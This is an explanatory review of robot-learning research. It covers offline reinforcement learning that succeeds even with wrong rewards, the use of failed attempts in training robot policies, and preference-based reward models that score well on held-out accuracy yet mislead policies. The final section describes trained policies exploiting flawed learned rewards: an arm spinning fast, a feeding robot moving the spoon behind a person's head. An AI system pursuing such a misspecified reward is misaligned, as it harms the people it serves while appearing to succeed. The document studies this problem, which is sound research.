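PEVI works backwards from the last step. If an attempt lasted the full 20 steps, nothing remains to be earned afterwards, so the value at the end is 0. If the record stops early, PEVI gives that point a value below anything the agent could otherwise earn. Suppose this value is −25. The two routes then have roughly these values:

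| Reward in the log | Route into the lava | Route to the key |
|---|---|---|
| True | −26 | +0.9 |
| Zero everywhere | −25 | 0 |
| Random, 0 to 1 per step | below −5 | above 0 |
| Reversed | −24 | −0.9 |

PEVI goes to the key every time, even when the log contains rewards for lava and penalties for the key. It follows the only recorded route that doesn't break off, which happens to lead to the key.

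### Staying inside the log

The same reasoning applies to larger problems. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody programmed the constraint:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r̃(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ 0.

Here r̃ is the logged reward, whether or not it is correct, and c is 0 if the log covers taking that action in that situation and 1 if it doesn't. Since c is never negative, a policy can meet the constraint only by never leaving the log's coverage. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the log a *survival instinct*. Choosing a recorded action at each step is not enough, because it can lead to a situation where the log has no action to follow. In the grid world, imitation took only recorded actions until it reached the lava.

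Training then needs the reward only to choose among policies that stay within the behavior recorded in the log. If all of these do well on the real task, any reward will give a good result. Li and colleagues call this *positive data bias*. They measure it by the largest shortfall in true reward, ε, among the policies that training could produce from the wrong rewards under consideration, and call the log 1/ε-positively biased.

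A log from the best possible policy has unlimited positive bias, because staying within the log requires doing what that policy did. Positive bias can also come from *length bias*, where longer attempts tend to be better. Length bias is common when recording stops after a fall or when a person steps in to prevent damage. A log can have positive bias without coming from an expert, as in the grid world, where most attempts were bad.

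### Where wrong rewards were enough

The main tests used logs from D4RL, a widely used benchmark. A one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker have to move forward, and their attempts end if they fall. Attempts by Half Cheetah, a running robot, always last 1,000 steps. "Medium" logs come from a moderately good policy, and "medium-replay" logs contain attempts from several policies, recorded while an agent was learning. The table gives average scores for ATAC, on a scale where a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

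| Log | Average in the log | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
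| Half Cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half Cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium hopper log, ATAC did better with each wrong reward than with the true one. The true reward includes a bonus for every step spent upright, so reversing it penalises the hopper for not falling. After training on the reversed reward, the hopper still stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 457 in the log and 808 after training on the true reward. The pendulum controller avoided further penalties by falling over, but the hopper had nothing to gain from ending early because the offline algorithm gave a low value to any point where the record stopped.

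On the medium-replay logs, wrong rewards did worse than the true reward but still beat imitation by a wide margin. These logs contain more ways of staying upright, some slow, and the algorithm needs a reward to tell which are better. Half Cheetah has no length bias, because all its attempts last equally long. On its medium log, wrong rewards did about as well as imitation, but on its medium-expert log, which contains both good and mediocre running, they did much worse. On its expert log, however, wrong rewards scored 92 to 93, close to the true reward's 94.

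These results contradict the common advice to make a log as varied as possible. With a more varied log, the algorithm can find a better policy if the reward is correct, but a wrong reward can then cause harm in more ways.

The other algorithms gave mixed results. PSPI behaved much like ATAC, and the decision transformer's scores usually changed little with the reward. CQL scored 81.4 on the medium walker log with the true reward and only 2.0 with zero reward, but the researchers had also removed the recorded falls from the hopper and walker logs when they tested wrong rewards. With the falls removed, CQL scored 2.1 even with the true reward. Removing the falls was therefore enough to explain the collapse on this log, so the result isn't strong evidence that CQL needs correct rewards.

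### Robot-arm tasks

Li and colleagues also ran experiments on 15 tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems such as opening a door or inserting a peg. Each log contained 10 attempts from a scripted policy and 100 from a noisy version of it. They tested the trained policies on goal positions that were not in the logs.

With reversed rewards, ATAC had a higher success rate than imitation on 9 of the 15 tasks. It inserted the peg in 92% of attempts, compared with 82% with the true reward and 58% for imitation. It did badly on other tasks. It picked an object out of a bin in only 37% of attempts, compared with 72% for imitation, but it succeeded in only 41% with the true reward, so reversing the reward was not the main problem there. IQL was more sensitive to the reward in some cases, and its success rate at inserting the peg fell from 60% with the true reward to 11% with reversed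 rewards.

The reversed reward favoured failure. The true reward ranged from −1 to 0 per step, so reversing it gave the arm between 0 and 1 for each step until it finished. Failed attempts ran for 500 steps and usually collected far more than successful ones. But the log recorded a success as ending in a state where the robot could remain indefinitely, while a failed attempt timed out. A pessimistic algorithm therefore assumed that little further reward would follow the end of a failed attempt.

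### How the goal got into the log

Li and colleagues added the mark for a completed task, which is effectively a success label. In the original version of Meta-World, successes and failures all last 500 steps, and they note that such logs generally have no positive bias. With the mark added, their logs still recorded which attempts had succeeded, even after they had set every reward to zero.

Removing the falls from the hopper and walker logs also added information about the goal. A fall normally counts as a final state, so a policy could fall and still stay within the logged data. With the falls removed, each record that had ended in a fall stopped just before it, and the algorithm learned to avoid the movements that led there. Li and colleagues had to remove the falls partly because D4RL does not store a valid next state after a fall.

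Finally, they used the true score in trial runs to choose how pessimistic each algorithm should be, separately for every log and every kind of reward. The decision transformer had no such setting. The choice was among at most four settings, so it could carry no more than 2 bits about the goal, but someone who didn't know the true reward could not have made it this way. The results therefore show that a good policy was available from the wrong rewards under a suitable setting, but not that an engineer without the true reward would have found it. Choosing settings from only two runs was also unreliable. On one hopper log with random rewards, PSPI scored about 101 in the trial runs and 58.8 in the final ten.

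The effect is still real, because engineers do stop robots before they fall, mark tasks as complete and tune their algorithms. But good behaviour after offline training doesn't by itself show that a robot learned the goal from the success labels. If an arm reliably puts the red cup on the tray, it may have learned to do so from those labels, or because an operator stopped recording whenever it reached for the blue cup. In the second case, it might behave the same way if trained with every label set to zero.

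### When the log points the wrong way

The same tendency can work against the user. Li and colleagues caution that if a log's bias runs against the user's intention, even the right reward will not produce the right behaviour. In the grid world, this would happen if recording stopped when the agent reached the key but continued after it touched lava. Under the true reward, reaching the key would then be worth about 0.9 − 25, or −24, and the lava route about −1.2. The algorithm would learn to walk into the lava because the recordings continue there.

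In the cup example, suppose the operator stopped every recording in which the arm picked up a blue cup, and someone later wants a robot that delivers blue cups. They could relabel the log to reward progress towards the blue cup, but a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm would still avoid the cup because every recording of the arm picking it up ends early. Someone would have to record complete attempts with the blue cup. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about social biases in data, which engineers can't easily correct by changing the reward.

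This also limits what an engineer can learn from the failures in a log. If the recordings stop at the moment of failure, training may teach the robot to avoid the situations that came before, whether or not the recordings are labeled as failures. Those situations may be dangerous, or a nervous operator may just have pressed the stop button.

### Using the effect and testing for it

A camera program may mislabel some attempts, and a carefully collected log can keep those errors from ruining the policy. A team may also be able to teach safe behaviour without recording any accidents. In a further test, Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe moment from logs of simulated vehicles and ran ATAC and PSPI on what remained. The results were often comparable with those of algorithms designed for safety, but on the tasks that involved driving in circles, both algorithms exceeded the safety limit by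 a factor of more than two. The researchers call these results preliminary. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) instead keeps collisions in the data and uses offline reinforcement learning to reduce crashes indoors without making navigation worse.

To find out what the reward contributes, Li and colleagues propose training each algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one. They estimate a log's positive bias as

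J* / (J* − J_worst),

where J* is the best achievable score and J_worst the lowest score from the three wrong rewards. The bias is infinite if J_worst reaches J*. Taking 100 as the best score, the ATAC results give about 12 for the medium hopper log and 1.7 for the medium-expert Half Cheetah log. A high score on the hopper log is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm makes good use of rewards.

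The same check would work for the cup robot. Engineers could train one policy with the correct success labels and another with labels that reward delivering the blue cup. If both deliver the red cup, the labels did not determine the choice. This requires a second training run and some test attempts, but no new training data.

This finding has since affected how researchers choose benchmarks, especially for methods that learn a reward from people's preferences. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that most such methods had been tested on D4RL, where an agent can do well even if the learned reward is completely wrong, and calls for data that make this harder. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) mainly uses a different benchmark for the same reason. *D5RL* (2024) makes a related complaint that scores on the most popular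 offline datasets are approaching the maximum and may not reflect realistic tasks.

Li and colleagues' main experiments date from 2023, and they left logs of camera images for future work. Robot policies in 2026 usually work from camera images, and some vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn from failures by receiving each action's advantage as an extra input during training. The 2023 scores may not carry over to these newer policies, but researchers could run the wrong-reward test on those policies' logs too.

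## Do robots improve when failed attempts stay in the training data?

A policy that imitates its own failed attempts learns to repeat them. Engineers who let a large policy practise on a robot can discard the failures, label them as bad, train the policy away from the actions that failed, or replace those actions with better ones. Methods of each kind have raised success rates. In most of the clear gains, however, the better action came from a person, an earlier success or another model, and the failure only showed where the robot needed it.

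### How RECAP labels actions

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, introduced RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method for training π0.6 on its own attempts. RECAP keeps the failures and labels individual actions within them. It works in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
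2. A program turns the label into a reward for every step. The last step of a success earns 0, the last step of a failure earns −C, where C is a large constant, and every other step earns −1.
3. A *value function*, a network that receives the robot's observations and the instruction, learns to predict the total reward from each moment to the end of the attempt. In a successful attempt, this total is minus the number of steps left. In a failed one, it is far lower.
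4. The program estimates the advantage of each action from what happened over the next 50 steps, or one second.
5. The policy trains on all the recorded actions, with a line of text as an extra input. The text is "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't. Corrections by a human operator always get the positive label.

When the robot later works on its own, it always receives "Advantage: positive". The estimate in step 4 is

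A = (reward over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now),

where V is the value function's prediction. This is how RECAP gets from one label per attempt to a label for each action. In a shorter account for general readers, Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the company gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. A robot that picks it up at the wrong angle may fail only later, when it tries to insert it. Suppose the value function predicts −400 just before the grasp, meaning 400 more steps. If it predicts −330 one second after a good grasp, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = +20. After a bad grasp it may predict −700, because earlier attempts that continued from such a grasp often failed. The advantage is then −350, so the grasp gets the negative label even though the failure came later.

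Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the new data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they lowered the share to about 10%. A negative label therefore often marks a slow action rather than one that led to failure. The rule for corrections assumes that human operators always choose good actions.

### What a negative label can teach

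Suppose a log holds 100 grasps of a cup, 60 by the rim and 40 by the body, and 12 of the rim grasps and 28 of the body grasps are labeled positive. A policy that learned this data perfectly would grip the body 70% of the time (28 of 40) when given "Advantage: positive". It would do the same if engineers had deleted the 60 grasps labeled negative.

The failures still matter indirectly. They help train the value function that assigns the labels, and they often contain sound actions that receive a positive label. The network uses mostly the same parameters for positive and negative labels, so it may also learn about scenes and movements in general from the negative examples. Physical Intelligence keeps the failures partly because models tend to generalise best from a lot of data.

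Engineers can also make the policy avoid bad actions more strongly. RECAP omits the label from 30% of training examples, so the same network learns how the robot behaves without one. When the robot acts, engineers can exaggerate the difference:

new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × [π(a | s, positive) / π(a | s)]ᵝ.

In the example, β = 1 gives 70% body grasps and β = 2 gives 89%. Amin and colleagues used β = 1 by default, because high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

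The value function can undervalue good actions in failed attempts because it predicts how attempts continued under the people and policies that produced the data, not how well a better policy could have continued. In the previous section's log of cup attempts, the arm tossed every cup it held by the body, and only 20% of those tosses worked. RECAP would probably rate the body grip below the less reliable rim grip, because the arm always lowered the cups it held by the rim. Another round of practice could correct this mistake if the arm sometimes lowered a cup it held by the body. Amin and colleagues chose this kind of estimate because it was simple and reliable, and they acknowledge that others could be better.

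### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues compared the final policies with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, measuring failure rate and throughput (successful completions per hour). Adding the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate for making double espressos and folding diverse laundry. They tested diverse laundry on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. For assembling cardboard boxes in a factory, throughput fell after the first round but reached twice its starting level after the second. The final policy folded and labelled boxes within the ten-minute limit about 90% of the time.

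The coffee, diverse laundry and box assembly tasks all used human corrections. The coffee data included 429 corrected attempts and 414 autonomous ones, the diverse laundry data 287 and 450, and each round of box assembly 360 and 600. The robot practised entirely alone only on T-shirts and shorts, in two rounds of 300 attempts. Throughput still rose by 50%, and the success rate passed 90% after the first round. Practice can help without corrections, at least when the robot already succeeds often, but these attempts included many successes as well as failures.

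None of the experiments removes only the failed attempts. The closest is a comparison with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions but gives very little weight to those with a low advantage. On the same T-shirt and shorts data, AWR reached a reasonable success rate but produced much slower policies than RECAP. This is some evidence for labelling bad actions instead of nearly ignoring them. However, the AWR policy started from a version of the model that had never trained with advantage labels, which may explain part of the gap.

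### The shirt with its collar up

Amin and colleagues also targeted a single error, because an overall success rate doesn't show which errors practice removes. Each attempt began with an orange T-shirt laid flat on the table in the same position. The policy fine-tuned on demonstrations often folded the shirt incorrectly from that position. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot folded the shirt within 200 seconds and left the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time and worked quickly.

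The paper is inconsistent about how the robot learned the correct fold. The main text attributes the result to reinforcement learning alone, "without any intervention data or additional demonstrations", but the appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous attempts and 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. If the main text is right, the policy must have left the collar facing up in some of its early attempts, and people's success labels distinguished those from the rest. If training included the corrected attempts, operators may have shown the robot what to do hundreds of times, always with a positive label. The result would then be much weaker evidence of what a robot can learn from its own failures.

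Either way, the robot learned to do more than avoid a badly placed collar. It could have avoided one by leaving the shirt alone, but an untouched shirt also counted as a failure. Its 97% success rate therefore means it nearly always finished the fold.

It is less clear that the robot learned the intended goal. Every attempt used the same shirt in the same position, so several rules fit the result, as with the red and blue cups.

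| What the policy may have learned | Usual position | Shirt laid face down | Person asks for the collar to face down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sequence of movements that works from this position | Up | Probably down | Up |
| To leave the collar facing up | Up | Up | Up |
| To leave the collar the way the person asks | Up | Up | Down |

The experiment covers only the first column of outcomes. Amin and colleagues describe it as the removal of a specific failure mode, and their data support that narrower claim. Physical Intelligence separately reports that a robot using a RECAP policy folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home, but that policy had presumably practised on eleven kinds of clothing rather than on the orange shirt.

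The word "removal" may be too strong, because the bad folds stayed in the training data with a negative label and the policy may still be able to produce them. Researchers could check this by giving it the input "Advantage: negative". If the robot then left the collar facing down, training would have taught it to associate the two folds with different inputs without making it unlearn the error. The robot would still be useful, because its operators always give it the positive label.

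### When labelled failures made policies worse

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, got the opposite result with a simpler label. LEAF is a benchmark of 40 simulated tasks in which a hidden property, such as a transparent lid on a box, makes the obvious strategy fail. It mainly tests general-purpose models that retry after a failure, but the researchers also fine-tuned two VLAs, π0.5 and DM0.5-MEM, on recorded attempts. DM0.5-MEM also receives earlier camera frames from the current attempt.

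They trained each VLA once on successes alone and once on both successes and failures. For the mixed data, they added "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" to the instruction, and they always used "Outcome: success" in the tests. The table shows how many task instances each policy solved within three attempts.

| Policy | New instances (of 31), successes only | New instances, failures added | Training instances (of 62), successes only | Training instances, failures added |
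|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 training steps | 5 | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| π0.5, 50,000 training steps | 7 | 2 | 13 | 10 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 6 | 1 | 14 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and a gap at least as large as 7 against 2 would occur about 15% of the time even if both versions of π0.5 were equally good. But results were worse with the added failures in all six comparisons, including those on instances that appeared in training, so the failures probably hurt performance. The only increase was in first attempts on new instances, where π0.5 went from 2 to 3 after 30,000 steps.

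Xie and colleagues point out that both versions trained for the same length of time, so each failed attempt took the place of a successful one. In the published LEAF data for these kinds of tasks, failures outnumber successes by about two to one. If the training mixture was similar, adding failures cut the policy's exposure to successes by about two thirds. The researchers don't claim that this caused the decline, because their experiment can't separate it from other causes.

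An outcome label covers a whole attempt, including the stages that went well before a failure. If a task has five stages and each works 60% of the time, 60 out of 100 attempts get through the first stage but only about 8 finish. The outcome label then marks 52 sound first stages as part of a failure, whereas a good value function could give many of them a positive label. Success labels are also imprecise. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the arm, 87% of its first-attempt successes contained an error that it then repaired.

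The failures in LEAF's recordings also came from general-purpose models controlling the arm, not from π0.5, so some of the mistakes may be ones that π0.5 would never make. RECAP uses the policy's own attempts, which show the situations it gets into. In the LEAF experiment, only the successful recordings showed the right action.

### Using failures to evaluate actions

A team can also use failed attempts to train a *critic*, a network that estimates how promising each situation is, without having the policy imitate them. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, on three real-world, two-armed tasks with soft pouches and bags. The critic learned from both successes and failures, while the policy imitated only demonstrations, human corrections and its own successful attempts. The critic's estimates determined how much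 weight each action from those successful attempts received.

On the three tasks, success rates rose from 36%, 44% and 12% to 60%, 78% and 22% in an initial stage, then to 92%, 88% and 38% with further training. The final figures may be slightly high because they come from the best versions the team observed. A robot can therefore improve a great deal without imitating failed actions under any label. This one learned the right actions from its own successes and from the operators. Corrections alone were not enough, since a policy trained on equal parts demonstrations and corrections did worse than the original on two of the three tasks.

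Corrections also make an attempt harder to label. When an operator corrects the robot partway through, labelling the whole attempt a success would reward the mistake that needed correcting, and labelling it a failure would penalise the operator's help. Fang and colleagues therefore apply the label only to what the policy does after the last correction.

*FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) turns the evaluation into an explicit penalty. Its evaluator predicts both progress and the risk of eventual failure, because the two can conflict. Pushing a misaligned connector towards its socket looks like progress but may jam it, while pulling back to realign it looks like a setback. A small policy first learns from successful demonstrations, then practises with rewards for progress and confirmed success, minus a penalty for predicted risk.

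After 300 practice attempts per task, this policy succeeded 91% of the time at inserting a peg and 93% at stacking cups, compared with 82% and 88% without the penalty. Tan and colleagues trained each version only once, so luck could explain some of the difference. The comparison also tests the effect of the penalty rather than the failures, because both evaluators had learned from failed attempts. The right actions came from the demonstrations and the robot's own trials. The researchers warn that a penalty for risk can discourage useful corrective actions.

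The failure signal can also specify what went wrong. In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 124,354 attempts by π0.5, about 70% of them failures, and annotated 29,500 with categories of error that distinguish, for instance, losing grip of an object from picking up the wrong one. A multimodal model proposed the annotations, and people checked and corrected some of them.

The team then trained a reward model that gives credit for progress and success and subtracts penalties for the errors it detects. On five simulated tasks, practice with this reward raised average success from 38.0% to 50.6%. Average success reached only 40.8% when the policy practiced with the simulator's success label, and 40.0% with a learned reward for progress and success without the penalties. The annotations gave the policy more information about what was wrong with an attempt, but it still had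 to find the right action by trial and error.

### Pushing away from a failed action

Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, retrain a policy between one attempt and the next. After a failure, the arm returns to its starting pose and the objects stay where they are. A program finds the short action sequences after which the estimated value dropped most. For each of them, it samples alternatives from the current policy, discards those that are too similar to the failed sequence or too different from it, and keeps the ones that a critic scores highest. Ten training steps, which take a few seconds, then minimise

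loss = −log σ( β [ℓ(failed) − ℓ(alternative)] ),

where ℓ is the policy's error in reproducing an action sequence, β sets the strength of the preference and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls if the policy becomes better at producing the alternative or worse at producing the failed sequence. During the retry, FAR also adds small random variations to the robot's movements.

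Hao and colleagues tested the parts of this method separately in six simulated settings, allowing up to five attempts. All versions except the plain retry included the random variations.

| What changes between attempts | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the robot simply tries again | 68.3% |
| Random variations only | 72.0% |
| Push away from failed actions, without alternatives | 61.3% |
| Train on the alternatives, without pushing away | 72.9% |
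| Both (FAR) | 74.9% |

Pushing the robot away from failed actions without offering an alternative was worse than doing nothing. On a door-opening task, it cut success to 44.0%, compared with 86.7% for random variations alone. The robot can avoid a failed action in many ways, and most of them don't open the door. The complete method performed best, but its 2-point lead over training on the alternatives alone is about as large as the variation between training runs.

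The alternatives came from the policy itself, and the critic that chose among them had learned from human demonstrations. FAR can therefore help a robot switch to an action it already had some chance of taking. The experiments used small policies trained for single tasks, so they don't show whether the same update would work for a VLA.

### Repairing failed attempts

An operator can supply a better action directly. In a test on two real tasks, Zhao and colleagues let π0.5 fail by missing a grasp, dropping an object or placing it badly, and operators then completed the task. The researchers added these corrections to one policy's training data, and the same amount of ordinary demonstrations from normal starting positions to another's. The policy trained on the corrections scored 7.0 percentage points higher, roughly 86% against 79%, but with 50 trials per task, chance could account for the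 difference. The added data did not include the failed actions, which only determined which situations the operators demonstrated.

In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to produce such corrections without an operator. They first train three networks on videos of people handling objects and adapt them to the robot. One network proposes actions, another predicts their consequences, and the third scores how close the predicted situation is to success. Given a moment from a failed attempt, their method, DGAC, finds a similar moment from a successful one and uses the context of both to generate several possible actions. The action with the best predicted outcome replaces the failed one in the training data.

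For each task, the robot started with 25 demonstrations and then practised in two rounds of 20 attempts. People reset the scene and labelled the outcomes but gave no corrections. The average success rate across seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81%. The robot learned the right actions from the human videos, the demonstrations and its own successes.

To check the repairs directly, the researchers also returned the robot to 30 situations from failed attempts and had it carry out proposed actions before the original policy continued. The robot recovered in 19 cases with the action DGAC ranked highest, in 10 with the middle-ranked action and in one with the lowest-ranked action.

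DGAC's corrections can still be wrong. People examined 37 failed attempts and found 8 in which the robot had reached a point where it could no longer complete the task. DGAC still produced training examples for 3 of those 8, and these examples made up about 7% of its corrections. It worked best on small errors, where a successful attempt offered a close match.

### Credit, corrections and training time

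The strongest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained several policies on the same recorded attempts at five of the seven tasks and varied only the corrections. RECAP without its human corrections succeeded 62.7% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a policy trained with DGAC's corrections. Success was 52.0% with corrections chosen at random from the same proposed actions and 48.0% with the lowest-ranked ones, so bad corrections were worse than none. The researchers argue that without better actions, failures "mainly teach the policy what to avoid".

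Corrections aren't always necessary. In a separate comparison on these tasks, the initial policy succeeded 41.3% of the time, and RECAP without corrections raised this to 61.3%. This fits the T-shirt and shorts result. If a robot sometimes succeeds, training can make the actions that led to success more common, and the failures help identify which actions those are.

There is less evidence that labelling individual actions explains the difference between RECAP and the LEAF experiment. When Hao and colleagues blamed every action in a failed attempt instead of only the most suspicious ones, average success fell from 74.9% to 72.0%, a much smaller relative decline than those in LEAF. RECAP also had a head start, because its model had already trained with advantage labels on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, while the LEAF policies first received outcome labels during fine-tuning.

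Researchers could more easily settle the effect of training time by repeating the LEAF experiment with the same number of successful examples and adding the failures through extra training steps. If the decline disappeared, the failures had mainly been taking training time away from the successes. If it persisted, the labels or the failures themselves would be the more likely cause. Researchers could then test the labels by giving each action a value-based label instead of giving the whole attempt one outcome label.

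## Why can an accurate learned reward point to the wrong goal?

When a policy trains on a reward model's scores, any error in the model becomes part of what the policy pursues. Engineers usually check the model by counting how often its scores match people's judgments about which of two attempts held out from training was better. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model can do well on this check and still produce bad behaviour when a policy trains on it, a problem the paper calls *reward misidentification*.

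### Learning a reward from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to give either one a score. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns such choices into scores. It assumes that a person prefers attempt B to attempt A with probability

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))],

where r adds up the reward of every step in an attempt. Only the difference between the two totals matters. If an attempt that puts the cup on the tray has a total of 2 and one that drops it has 0.5, the formula predicts that a person will choose the first 82% of the time. Training adjusts the reward network to make the recorded choices more probable. If people always choose the first attempt, training widens the gap, and at a gap of 3 the prediction reaches 95%.

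Failed attempts provide much of the contrast the network learns from. If every attempt put the red cup on the tray equally well, people would have no preference, and the network could fit their answers by giving all attempts the same score. If the robot drops the cup in one attempt, the network can learn to score that attempt lower. But a choice between two attempts provides at most one bit of information and doesn't include the reason. If the attempts also differ in speed and direction of approach, the network can fit the choice using either of those differences.

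*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this approach practical for large networks. People compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and usually took three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well on eight tasks as robots trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from about 900 comparisons. The researchers also stopped the simulator from ending an attempt when the robot fell, because early endings would have revealed part of the goal, as early endings did in the offline logs.

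Comparing two attempts also cancels some irrelevant influences. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses rewards that are the sum of two parts, one that depends on the action and one that depends only on the situation. If people rate everything lower in a dim room, the ratings of two attempts in that room fall by the same amount, so the difference between them stays correct. However, subtraction can't remove the influence of a cue that differs between the two attempts, such as the colour of the cup.

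### Three tasks and 52,326 comparisons

Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. The experiments are several years old and used small networks that received measurements, such as joint angles and distances, instead of camera images.

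For each task, the researchers recorded 324 attempts by an expert policy, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. They compared every pair of attempts, 52,326 in total, and used the true reward to label the better one, so the labels contained no mistakes. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and averaged the results over three training runs.

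| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the true reward | Success after training on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 83% | 10% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99% | 60% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 97% | 1% |

The fault lay in the learned reward, not the training algorithm. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 by that reward, while the policy that fed people almost perfectly scored 124. The worse policy also scored higher in the other two tasks. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. The reward model had correctly rated an attempt with a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it rated a folded arm spinning very fast far above both.

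### Past the mouth and behind the head

The feeding error is the easiest to follow. The true reward includes a penalty for the distance between the spoon and the mouth, whichever side the spoon is on. One of the reward model's inputs is a signed distance, which is positive on one side of the mouth and negative on the other.

In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The good attempts brought it close and the bad ones left it further away, so "a smaller distance is better" and "a smaller signed distance is better" explained people's choices equally well. Signed distance, measured here in centimetres, is positive in front of the mouth and negative past it, so the two rules rank attempts differently only when the spoon goes past the mouth.

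| Position of the spoon | Signed distance | Score if distance counts | Score if signed distance counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | −20 | +20 |

The model learned a reward close to the last column. A policy trained on this reward can improve its score by moving the spoon to the mouth, and improve it further by continuing past the mouth to behind the person's head. The policy still fed the person in 60% of attempts, perhaps because the route behind the head leads past the mouth.

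The many failures in the log came from disturbing an expert with random actions, so they show a spoon that shakes, spills or never arrives. They rarely show a robot moving smoothly and deliberately to the wrong place, which is what a policy does when it optimises a wrong reward.

### What made the error worse

More comparisons of the same kind helped some tasks much more than others. Success at Feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with all 52,326, but success at Itch Scratching never got much above 1%. In a simpler task, a simulated robot had to run, and the true reward depended almost entirely on its forward speed. The learned reward for this task was wrong with 780 comparisons and roughly right with 7,140.

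Irrelevant inputs, or *distractor features*, did a lot of harm in Reacher. Joint speeds have no effect on its true reward, but in the recorded attempts they happened to rise slightly with it. The learned reward therefore included a small bonus for speed, and the arm collected a large total reward by spinning. Removing the distractors greatly improved the policy in Reacher but didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which a correct reward also needs.

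Noisy labels made the policies worse without lowering the reward model's accuracy much. One model matched the labels on 99.5% of the validation pairs and still produced a worse policy than another that matched 98.5% and had trained on less data. In a test where simulated users mislabelled under 3% of the pairs, adding comparisons seemed to make the policy worse.

The largest effect came from withholding information from the reward model. In a separate comparison on Feeding, a reward model given all the relevant information led to 97% success. When the model lacked information about the food, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the robot did not need that information to do the task. The reward model did need it to learn from people's choices that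 the food mattered.

Itch Scratching was difficult for a different reason. A scratch requires contact at the right spot, some movement since the last contact, and limited force. The model received the measurements needed to detect this combination but didn't learn to do so. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had just happened, which in effect supplied part of the goal by hand.

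### Why the accuracy test missed it

The accuracy test used 60 further attempts, generated in the same way as the training data. If one such attempt in 1,000 takes the spoon behind the head, there is a 94% chance that none of the 60 does. In that case, the test can't show how the model scores that behaviour.

Training can make a rare behaviour common. Suppose the reward model scores the rare attempts 1 point above all others. By the earlier formula for reward training, their share of attempts rises from 0.1% to 0.7% with β = 0.5, and to 96% with β = 0.1, which allows much larger changes. The reward model and its test accuracy are the same in both cases.

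Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a general limit for this kind of training. In the notation used here, it is

shortfall ≤ (1/2β) × C × V.

The shortfall is measured against a policy trained on the true reward, and includes the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. V is the variance of the gap between the true and learned rewards on the labelled examples. C is the largest ratio between how common an outcome can become after training and how common it was among those examples, whether training uses the learned reward, the true reward or any mixture of the two. In the example, an outcome goes from 0.1% to 96%, so C is at least 957. Testing on more examples of the same kind gives engineers information about V but not about C. Luo and colleagues avoid this limitation by also examining the policies that a reward model produces.

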